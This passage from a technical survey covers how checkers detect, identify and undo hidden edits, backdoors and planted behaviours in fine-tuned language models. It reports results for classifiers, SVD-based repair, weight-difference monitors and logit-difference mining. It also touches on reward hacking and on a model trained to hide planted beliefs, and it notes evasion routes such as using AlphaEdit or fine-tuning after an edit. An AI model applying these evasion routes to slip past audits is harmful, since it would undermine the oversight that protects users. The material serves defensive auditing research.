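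Separate numbers for accuracy and frequency proved useful on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The first method reported that the model gave harmful or unethical advice, with an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). It also detected that the answers had shortened from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman, for example when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. The methods found real differences, such as shorter answers, repetition and, in one case, invented facts, but neither detected the assumption about gender.

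Kempf and colleagues looked for the reason and found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to reveal such an assumption. They drew 200 more answers to each of the 57 from both models, and fewer than 7% of the answers assumed the user was a woman. At that rate, the 57 prompts would have produced about four such answers in the original comparison. The unmodified Gemma made the assumption about as often, so those four would not have distinguished the models. The judge was also unreliable, counting the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as general advice in another.

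Prompts about clothes, dating and personal safety might well have exposed the assumption, but a checker would have to suspect a problem related to gender before writing them.

To go beyond a fixed prompt set, a language model can write its own prompts as it goes. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2026) built agents that question two models for up to ten rounds, follow up anything odd and then report either a difference or none. The agents seldom reported a difference between identical models. When the researchers planted behaviours that appeared only under a certain condition, the agents were much better at finding the behaviour than the condition. In one case, a model replied in French to prompts under 30 words, and an agent identified both the behaviour and the condition almost exactly. In another, the model switched to British spelling only when the prompt contained spelling errors, which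 none of the 50 starting prompts did. The agent instead reported an unrelated difference in how the models described themselves.

The agents also missed the gender assumption. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model's training, which changed so much else that the intended behaviour was not the most noticeable difference. That is a fair criticism of the test, but checkers could face the same problem with real models. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the length, format and tone of responses, and an attacker could hide a small harmful change among these.

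### How rare a behaviour can be and still show up

If n random prompts produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, as in the earlier calculation for 1,000 unchanged answers. For 3,000 prompts, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

If only one prompt in a million meets a condition, the chance that 3,000 random prompts all miss it is 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰, or 99.7%. The checker would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. Yet a service that handles a billion prompts a day would receive about 1,000 such prompts daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap between test sets of hundreds to thousands of prompts and deployed models that process billions a day.

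These figures assume the model fails every time the condition is met and the checker recognises the failure. If the model fails one time in ten, the checker needs ten times as many prompts. A statistical comparison also needs more than one instance of the failure. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share s of the edited model's answers and never in the original's, the scorer always recognises it, and the scores of all other answers vary at random. The AUC is then 0.5 + s/2. The behaviour would have to appear in about 18% of the edited model's answers within a group to reach the 0.59 needed in the ROME case. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss rare failures and ones designed by an adversary.

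Adding prompts helps most when they resemble what users will ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then searched the replies for misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody had listed. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and aimed to detect new misbehaviour at rates down to about 0.003%. By the rule of thumb, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 replies without a case of the misbehaviour. A company that adopts an edited model could do the same with its own users' conversations, and run the original model on them as well.

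Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a good score in training by unintended means). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which simulating more conversations would not have fixed.

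Testers can also extrapolate from a small test to a larger number of prompts. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each prompt in a small test would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. They then measured how the highest probability grew with the number of prompts. In an invented example, the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Their method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase, to 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. When they forecast misuse at 90,000 prompts from tests of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

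Other methods can detect rarer behaviors, but the checker has to specify what to look for. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a chosen prompt, using far fewer samples than simply repeating the prompt would require. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of extreme resource use, and its results varied substantially with the prompt distribution. A checker who has logits from both the original and edited models can instead amplify the difference between them. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), this raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.

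Extrapolating from ordinary prompts won't reveal a well-made backdoor. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues work because the riskiest prompts in a small test resemble the even riskier ones in a large deployment. But if a model behaves exactly like the original until a particular phrase appears, testing it on prompts without the phrase can't show how it will respond to the phrase. The checker then has to find the phrase or look for the change inside the model.

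## Detecting, identifying and undoing an edited fact

After an edit to a single fact, a model is often unusually confident in the new answer, and the change often stands out in the altered matrix. Researchers have used these signs to detect such edits, identify what they inserted, and restore the old answers.

### Labelling facts as edited or original

In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues built a classifier that labels one fact at a time as edited or original. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. The last two train a second network to predict the weight change for a given fact. For each method, they used 1,000 facts from zsRE and 1,000 from CounterFact, and kept the edits that worked.

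For each fact, the classifier receives the last-layer activations at the prompt's last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The prompt is a paraphrase, because a checker would not know the wording the editor used. The classifier, AdaBoost, takes a weighted vote among many small decision trees. It was trained on only 126 facts, half of them edited.

The table shows the classifier's F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that it flagged). Guessing gives about 50%.

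| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

ROME edits are the easiest to detect because they make the edited model so confident in its new answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5%, and its new answers 87% after ROME edits. The gap was 3.78 standard deviations in GPT-2 XL but only 0.34 in LLaMA 3.2 3B, so a classifier that relies on confidence may do worse on newer models.

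The other two methods leave a smaller gap in confidence between edited and unedited questions. MEND raises the model's confidence on unedited questions too, and MALMEN raises it only slightly on edited ones. Using only the probabilities, without the activations, improved the classifier's score for MEND edits to GPT-J on CounterFact from 59.4% to 76.5%. But precision was 63.5%, so the classifier also flagged more than half of the original facts.

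A checker who knows of no edits in the suspect model can edit the public base model and train the classifier on those edits. This worked well when the suspect model was an instruction-tuned version of the same base. For ROME edits from zsRE, the classifier scored 95% on the tuned GPT-2 XL, compared with 96.6% on the original.

Scores fell more when the classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. F1 stayed between 82.7% and 90.8% for ROME and between 70.4% and 76.8% for MEMIT. For MALMEN, training on zsRE and testing on CounterFact gave an F1 of 25.9% on GPT-J and 6.8% on GPT-2 XL. With equal numbers of edited and original facts, an F1 of 6.8% means the classifier detected at most 7% of the edited ones.

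Even the good scores look weaker in a realistic search, where nearly all the facts are original. For ROME on GPT-J and CounterFact, precision was 91.2% and recall 90.2%. These figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 8.7% of the original facts. At that rate, checking 10,000 facts, only one of them edited, would produce about 870 false alarms. The best result in the table, 98.0%, would still produce about 140.

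The checker also has to include the edited fact on the list. This is feasible for someone who suspects edits about a particular election or vaccine, but not for someone who has downloaded a model without suspecting any particular edit.

### Sorting harmful edits from harmless ones

Detecting an edit does not show whether it was a correction or an attack. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) therefore trained classifiers to sort answers into six classes. Four classes were for harmful edits (misinformation, offensive content, bias and dangerous advice), and the other two were for factual updates and unedited answers.

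They used 1,432 questions, four models and three editing methods. One method fine-tunes a single MLP layer, GRACE keeps new answers in a separate lookup table, and UnKE writes free text instead of single facts. Five of the eight classifiers used activations. The other three used the text of the question and answer, and two of those also used token probabilities, so all three could also be used on some closed models.

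The average F1 score was 74.5%, and even the best classifier was wrong in 13.8% of cases. Factual updates were the easiest class to recognise, and unedited answers were the hardest. The difficulty with unedited answers is a serious weakness, because a checker first needs to know whether there was an edit.

Much of the classifiers' accuracy may also have come from the topic of the question. The factual updates came from an encyclopaedic dataset, while many of the harmful edits answered questions about crime or minorities. A classifier given only the text scored 72% to 82%, not far below the 77% to 85% of the best classifier that used activations. A filter for harmful content could do a similar job without any information about edits.

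Li and colleagues also found only a weak link between how often the edits had worked and how well the classifiers sorted them, and concluded that failed edits leave traces too. That may be true, but a classifier that relies on the topic would show the same weak link.

The evidence is mixed on how well classifiers work on editing methods they weren't trained on. Mao and colleagues found that their classifier carried over poorly from one method to another. Li and colleagues were optimistic. When they trained on one method and tested on another, the score stayed above 60% of its usual level in 111 of 144 comparisons. But that threshold is low, and a classifier that recognises topics would easily exceed it.

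### Reading the new answer from the weights

EditScope, which Youssef and colleagues propose in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, needs no list of facts. It treats the edited matrix itself as the input, and trains part of the surrounding model to name the object that the edit inserted:

1. Make several hundred edits with known objects, one at a time, and save the edited matrix each time. Youssef and colleagues used 600, covering 20 relations such as birthplace and employer.

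2. Give the model a fixed input of five new tokens with random embeddings, which carry no meaning.

3. Put one of the saved matrices in its place in the model, and train the other weights of a single layer so that the model outputs the object of that edit. Do this for all 600 matrices, with the same input each time.

4. Insert the suspect matrix and read the output.

The input never changes, so any difference in the output must come from the matrix. The table gives the share of edits for which EditScope identified the right object, for relations in the training set and for new ones.

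| Editing method | Model | Familiar relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

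Youssef and colleagues think EditScope works because most editing methods make the new object far too prominent in the matrix. AlphaEdit does this much less, and EditScope fails on it almost completely. AlphaEdit is designed to protect other facts, so an attacker who chose it for that reason would also evade EditScope, even without intending to.

The object is also only part of the fact. If EditScope returns "Paris", the checker knows that the model now links something to Paris, but not what. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the relation from the edited matrix. On Llama 3, it was right 92.4% of the time when choosing between two relations, but only 26.6% of the time with 30, where guessing would be right about 3.6% of the time. On GPT-2 XL, it was right 64.9% of the time with 30 relations. The classifier can help a checker who already suspects a few relations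 choose between them, but neither it nor EditScope recovers the subject.

The checker also has to know which matrix to insert. A rank-one update adds a multiple of the same row to every row of the matrix. In the GPT models, more than 80% of these multiples had the same sign, so most rows moved in the same direction and became more alike. For some relations, the average similarity between rows rose more than 25-fold in GPT-J and more than 175-fold in GPT-2 XL, which makes the edited layer easy to spot. In Llama 3, the signs were split about evenly and the shifts cancelled out, so measuring row similarity did not reveal the edited layer.

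Another difficulty is getting the training examples. Youssef and colleagues made their 600 matrices by editing the original model. A checker who has only the suspect model would have to make new edits on top of the hidden one, an approach they did not try. If the original is available, subtracting one model's matrix from the other's is simpler and, as shown below, can reveal more.

### Removing the edit

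If the edit is among the largest components of the matrix's SVD, a checker can try to remove it by deleting those components. This requires no training and no information about the edit.

Suppose the original matrix is diag(1, 2), which multiplies the first coordinate of a key by 1 and the second by 2. An edit changes it to diag(11, 2). The SVD of the edited matrix has a piece of size 11 and a piece of size 2, and deleting the larger leaves diag(0, 2). The key (1, 0) gives the value (1, 0) with the original matrix, (11, 0) after the edit and (0, 0) after the deletion. The deletion removes the original 1 along with the edit because both were part of the same piece. The key (0, 1) gives (0, 2) with all three matrices.

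In real models, too, removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. Youssef and colleagues made 310 single ROME edits in each model and then deleted up to 15 pieces from the edited matrix. They counted an old answer as restored if the model's next token then matched the original model's, whether or not the answer was true. The table gives the best result for each model.

| Model | Pieces deleted | Old answer restored | New answer still given |
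|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave neither the original answer nor the edited one. The original GPT-2 XL, for example, placed National Highway 45 in Georgia. An edit changed the answer to Venezuela, and after the reversal the model answered Mexico.

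Results differ between models partly because the SVD isolates the edit more cleanly in some than in others. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the update ROME had added, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, and deleting it restored 87.1% of the old answers. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20 and the edit was spread over several pieces, so deleting one piece restored 5.5%.

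Deleting the pieces did little other damage. Youssef and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the edited and repaired models with the original's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For the edited prompts, the divergence fell from 11.6 after editing to 0.2 after the repair in GPT-J, and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5. On six standard language tasks, the repaired Llama 3 did as well as the edited one.

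Small edits are harder to remove. If the edit in the example had produced diag(1.5, 2), the largest piece would be the 2, and deleting it would destroy an unrelated fact while leaving the edit in place. AlphaEdit causes a similar problem in real models because its changes are not concentrated in the largest pieces. The best result for Llama 3 was 64%, which required deleting 2,162 of the 4,096 pieces in each edited matrix.

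A checker without the original answers would not know how many pieces to delete. For MEND edits in GPT-J, deleting one piece restored 71% of the old answers, but deleting two restored only 11%. For MEMIT edits in Mistral 7B, the best number was 54, and deleting only 15, the best number for ROME edits in Llama 3, left the new answer in place in about half the cases.

The method also works when a model contains many edits, though not always as well. Youssef and colleagues edited 1,000 facts at once in one test and 1,000 facts in ten batches of 100 in another.

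| Editing method | Model | Restored after one batch of 1,000 | Restored after ten batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | not reported | 81% |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 59% | 59% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 67% | not tested |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 49% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 81% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 63% | 62% |

For comparison, the best results for single MEMIT edits were 75% on Mistral and 55% on Qwen2.5. With AlphaEdit, the number of edits made almost no difference.

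These results partly contradict Mao and colleagues, who concluded that changes to the weights are difficult to undo without the original model. They measured reversal only for false facts placed in the prompt, where recovery was partial and unstable. The work on SVD shows that a checker can often undo a weight edit without the original. Downloading a clean copy is still much better, since the SVD method left a quarter of the false answers in place on Qwen2.5.

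Deleting pieces can also help show whether a matrix was edited. Youssef and colleagues ran 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages through 16 versions of each model, with zero to 15 pieces deleted, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with its original weights and 2.46 with edited weights. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.36 and 1.84. They give no error rate for this test, so it is unclear how often it would wrongly flag an unedited model.

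### Why the old answer can return

In the two-dimensional example, the old value was permanently lost, but real models often recover the old answer because they can reach the same fact by more than one route. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT leave most of these routes intact but drown them out with an exaggerated signal from the edited layer. Attention in later layers concentrates on that signal at the expense of everything else.

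They tested this by looking for one set of weights that many different edits depend on. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix, in which each zero sets the matching weight to zero. A single mask had to work for all 3,000 training edits, so it could not store the answer to each. They then applied it to 1,700 new edits involving the same ten kinds of relation.

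For ROME, the mask made the model rank the old answer above the new one in 82% of the new edits on GPT-2 XL, 79% on LLaMA 3.2 3B and 68% on Qwen2.5 7B. For MEMIT, the figures were 74%, 78% and 70%. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited matrix. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing instead, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on those weights.

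The mask can repair some of the general damage from an edit, but it can also add to it. In GPT-2 XL, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after ROME edits and fell to 25.7 with the mask. In LLaMA 3.2, it rose from 9.5 to 10.8 after MEMIT edits, then to 12.5 with the mask.

If the old fact survives, the right input may bring it out. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 vectors to place before each question, without changing the model's weights. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts whose old answers they knew, then tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's first choice of next token matched the original model's in 80.1% of cases, about seven percentage points more than with the mask on the same tests. One of the five methods was AlphaEdit,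 whose edits EditScope can barely read, and on GPT-2 XL the prefix restored the old answer for 80% of them.

Baser and colleagues also trained a prefix made of ordinary tokens, which restored 49% of the old answers. Training the prefix requires access to the model's weights, but anyone could then paste it into a chat window. A checker could ask each question with and without the prefix and look at the answers that change.

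But a changed answer would not prove that someone had edited the fact. Baser and colleagues found that their approach also improved recall in unedited models, by 53.9% relative to ordinary questions. The prefix seems to bring out knowledge that a model has but does not normally use.

### Recovering the subject by subtraction

A checker who has the original model can find out much more. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) approached this as a privacy problem in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. Companies may use edits to erase personal data, and anyone with the weights from before and after the edit can work out whose data was erased. The same calculation lets an auditor check whether a publisher edited only the facts it declared.

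The method relies on the subject's key, because the rows of the update are built from it. In the two-dimensional example used to explain ROME, the only non-zero row of W′ − W points along the key (1, 0). For MEMIT, the method has four steps:

1. Subtract the original matrix from the edited one. The rank of the difference, which is the number of rank-one pieces needed to write it, gives the number of edited facts, N.

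2. Multiply the difference by C, the record of common key directions, to cancel the weighting that the editing method applied.

3. Use the SVD to find the N directions that the rows of the result span.

4. Put each name from a list of candidates into a general prompt, such as "The mother tongue of … is", run it through the original model and record the key. Then measure how much of the key lies along the N directions.

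If the columns of V are those directions and k is a candidate's key, the score is ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the N highest-scoring candidates are the suspects. In the two-dimensional example, without the weighting, the key (1, 0) scores 1, (1, 1) scores 0.71 and (0, 1) scores 0. A general prompt is good enough because the key depends mostly on the subject and very little on the words around it.

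Sun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with lists of about 2,000 candidates. For batches of 10 to 100 edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the method found an average of 93% to 100% of the edited subjects. It worked on AlphaEdit edits even though EditScope could not identify the object in them. It also found the subject in every ROME trial, but there were only five trials for each combination of model and dataset.

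Sun and colleagues also tried to find the subjects without using the weights, by comparing only the two models' next-token probabilities. With 100 edits, this found 43% to 69% of the subjects on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, compared with at least 94% when they used the weights.

The method needs a list of names, which is less demanding than the list of facts that the first classifier required. When Sun and colleagues expanded the list to ten million names from a film database, the share of subjects found dropped by no more than three percentage points. The checker does not need the editor's exact version of C, since an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well for MEMIT as one from 100,000. But if the true subject is missing from the list, the method can only return the closest wrong names.

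Once the subject is known, the next step is to find the relation. Edits make a model very certain of one answer, so Sun and colleagues looked for the prompt on which its uncertainty fell most. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. Each prompt's score is the fall in entropy divided by the entropy that remains. For example, a fall from 2 to 0.1 on a prompt about someone's employer gives a score of 19, while a fall from 2 to 1.6 on a prompt about their birthplace gives 0.25.

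Identifying the edited prompt is less reliable. After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the correct prompt ranked first out of 1,000 in 35% to 57% of cases, and in the top 20 in at least 94%. On zsRE, which uses questions instead of sentences to complete, it ranked first in 4% to 40%. Some errors came from the edits themselves. In one case, the correct prompt, about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, ranked 17th, behind prompts such as one about the location of its headquarters, because the edit had affected questions about places in general. A checker would count this as a side effect, so the wrong prompts can also be informative.

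Once the checker has the subject and a short list of prompts, they can give those prompts to both models and read the old and new answers. With 100 MEMIT edits and the 20 best prompts for each subject, Sun and colleagues recovered 74% to 81% of the original answers on CounterFact and 42% to 65% on zsRE.

An editor who expects this kind of check can hide the signal. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one.

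### How far the results carry over

All of these experiments used models with eight billion weights or fewer, except that Li and colleagues also included Llama 2 13B. Confidence rose much less in LLaMA 3.2 than in GPT-2 XL, and both EditScope and the SVD repair did worst on Qwen2.5, so the high scores on the GPT models are a poor guide to results on newer models.

The tests also require a good deal of knowledge about how the edit was made. The classifiers, EditScope, the mask and the prefix all learn from example edits, usually made with the same method as the hidden one. The SVD repair needs no examples, but the number of pieces to delete depends on the editing method. Subtraction requires a slightly different calculation for AlphaEdit than for MEMIT. A checker could try the known methods in turn, but this would produce more false alarms.

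Multiple edits don't necessarily prevent detection or repair. The SVD repair worked with 1,000 edits, and subtraction found more than 95% of the subjects after up to ten successive rounds of editing. EditScope, however, has only been shown to work on matrices with one edit each.

A more serious gap is that published models have usually had other training as well. When Youssef and colleagues tested their classifier on instruction-tuned models, they made the edits after the tuning. An attacker could instead edit the model first and then fine-tune it on harmless data. The difference between the suspect and original matrices would then contain both changes, so its rank would no longer give the number of edits. The edit could still work, since BadEdit's backdoors survived such fine-tuning in most cases.

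## Comparing a modified model with its original

Subtracting the original model from the modified one can reveal the subject of a single edit, but after fine-tuning the difference is too large to interpret directly. Several methods condense it into a short list of words. These methods require both models, but they work on ordinary web text or no text at all, so the checker does not need a prompt that brings out the changed behaviour. They may therefore expose a backdoor whose trigger the checker does not know.

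The methods differ in what they compare, which may be the two models' weights, their activations or their logits.

### Weights

In each layer, attention and the MLP each end in a matrix whose output the model adds to the token's vector. For each of these matrices, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the difference between the two models and its SVD:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

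If a is the vector that enters the matrix, the suspect model writes an extra amount that the base model would not:

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁ᵀa)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀa)u₂ + …

Each v is an input pattern, each u is the direction the model writes when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength. In the two-dimensional edit used to explain ROME, the difference has only one piece, with σ = 3. Its v is (1, 0), the edited key, and its u is (0, 1), the direction in which the edit changed the value.

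Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 largest pieces that fine-tuning produced in each matrix, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They used these directions to monitor a model in use. The monitor measures how closely each token's activation lines up with each u, records the highest and lowest values so far, and raises an alarm when an input falls outside that range. The nth normal input has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so the probability of a false alarm across t directions is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this drops below 1% after roughly 256,000 inputs.

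They tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of the triggered completions, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic. The monitor also flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, the kind of change that Pope and colleagues' comparison of answers had missed. But it can't flag a behaviour unless an input triggers it.

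The same directions can show what a publisher emphasised in training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models and had GPT-5.1 describe those that lined up most and least with each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emojis, compared with one or two for the other models. They then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would suit. Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

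A missing direction is weaker evidence than one that is found. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples examined from OLMo's public training data, but none of the descriptions for OLMo mentioned politics.

### From a direction to a list of words

To find a backdoor before anyone uses its trigger, the checker has to read the directions themselves. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a direction from the middle of the model, as if no further layers followed. If O is the matrix that turns the last activation into logits, the lens computes

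scores = O · norm(u)

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and sorting the scores gives a ranked list. A piece of the SVD stays the same if u and v both change sign, so the checker reads both u and −u.

The logit lens can mislead because later layers may move information from one direction to another. Suppose a two-dimensional model scores "whale" by the first coordinate of its final vector and "the" by the second, and its later layers swap the coordinates. The direction (0, 1) in a middle layer then becomes (1, 0) by the final layer. The logit lens ranks "the" first, although the direction makes the model more likely to write "whale".

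A J-lens corrects for this. It multiplies the direction by a matrix J that records how a small change at that layer affects the final vector, averaged over ordinary text. In the example, J swaps the coordinates, and the lens correctly returns "whale". The J++-lens refines this method by estimating J with less noise. It sorts activations into eight clusters, estimates a separate matrix for each, and gives little weight to matrices that produce incoherent word lists. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses both lenses to turn Zhong and Raghunathan's directions into words. Preparing a lens takes some computation, but the same lens works for all fine-tuned versions of a base model.

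### Activations

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject often shifts a model's activations even when the text has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built the Activation Difference Lens on this observation. They ran both models on 10,000 web texts and calculated the average difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For position j,

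δⱼ = average of (h_suspect,j − h_base,j)

where h is the activation. The logit lens can turn δ into a list of words, but Minder and colleagues got better lists with a method called Patchscope. It inserts δ into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, then reads which token the model would write next. They also added a multiple of δ to the suspect model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, which made it write text resembling its training data.

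One model had acquired a preference for cats after being fine-tuned only on lists of numbers. Its Patchscope list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with δ added began to write about "cozy cat coffee". The list for a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

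To test the method, Minder and colleagues gave the lists and altered answers to GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. Across 33 test models, it identified at least the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. When GPT-5 could only chat with the models, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. It identified the details less often. With the lists, it scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

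The checker may not need the exact version that the publisher started from. In one experiment, Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with an earlier version from before any chat training. The differences therefore included the effects of all the chat training as well as the later fine-tuning, but GPT-5 did about as well as it had with the exact starting version.

These results make the method look better than it is, though, because the test models had very uniform training data. If every training document is about baking cakes, a constant internal bias toward baking can help a model predict them. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the suspect model's activation that lay along δ with the base model's. This made the suspect models worse at predicting their training documents, but it made two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary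 text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

### Logits

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" after some ordinary sentence from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. Comparing the two models' answers would almost certainly miss this change. But the word's logit has risen by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, which may be among the largest rises in the vocabulary.

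Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these rises in three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position x, calculate for every token t in the vocabulary

   Δ(t, x) = logit_suspect(t, x) − logit_base(t, x)

2. At each position, keep the 100 tokens with the largest rises.

3. Count how often each token appears among those 100, and sort the tokens by that count.

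The method needs no access to weights or activations, but both models must use the same tokens, and the checker must see logits for the full vocabulary. A service that returns only the few most likely tokens would not be enough.

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if the rises were random, any given token would be in the top 100 at about 0.08% of positions. Words related to the modification appear there far more often. In a version of Llama 3.3 70B with planted beliefs, "AI" was in the top 100 at about 60% of positions and "chocolate" at 12.5%. But filler words such as "for" and "in" reached almost 8%, so a high count does not by itself show that a word is related to the modification.

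If a model has learned several things, a single list of tokens mixes them, so Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens whose logits tended to rise in the same places. In a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, this grouping separated the baking words from most of the coding words. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the artificial training documents.

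### When the training data is mixed

A dishonest publisher's fine-tuning would probably include a lot of legitimate data, so a useful method has to work when the training data is mixed. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding only one unrelated document for every ten with false facts weakened the traces considerably. When there were equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the training. In the smallest Llama model, the trace disappeared early, but that model had also learned the false facts less well.

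Kocher and colleagues repeated the comparison with versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about baking. They added between zero and two unrelated documents for every baking document. At every ratio, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens and helped GPT-5 describe the training better. The researchers suggest that the Activation Difference Lens needs one strong shift, while Diff Mining can also use small changes among very unlikely words.

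The result is convincing for this set of models but narrow, because they all came from one small base model and concerned one subject. Kocher and colleagues also compared Diff Mining with the logit-lens version of the activation method, although Patchscope had given better word lists in the earlier study.

The Llama model with planted beliefs, a copy of one made for a contest between auditing teams, was a harder case. Its makers taught it 52 invented claims about reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal them. One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text, with no search for any particular belief, produced a ranked list of words related to about a third of the 52 claims. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and matched a claim that reward models dislike a certain feature of Kotlin code. "Chocolate" ranked eighth and matched a claim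 that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it makes no sense. "Atomic" ranked eleventh, near the names of several metals, and matched a claim about quoting the atomic numbers of chemical elements.

The one-third figure overstates what an auditor with no prior knowledge would find, because Kocher and colleagues already had a list of beliefs to match the words against. They counted "math" and "Tech" as matches, but few people would investigate a model because of those words. Even "chocolate" identifies only the subject, so an auditor would still have to ask for recipes and notice what was wrong with them.

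The choice of text also affects the results. When Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text instead of English web pages, colour words ranked highest, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. School arithmetic problems brought up "odds" and "probability", which matched another belief. A checker can therefore learn more by running the method on several kinds of text, especially the kind the model will handle in use.

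### Crosscoders

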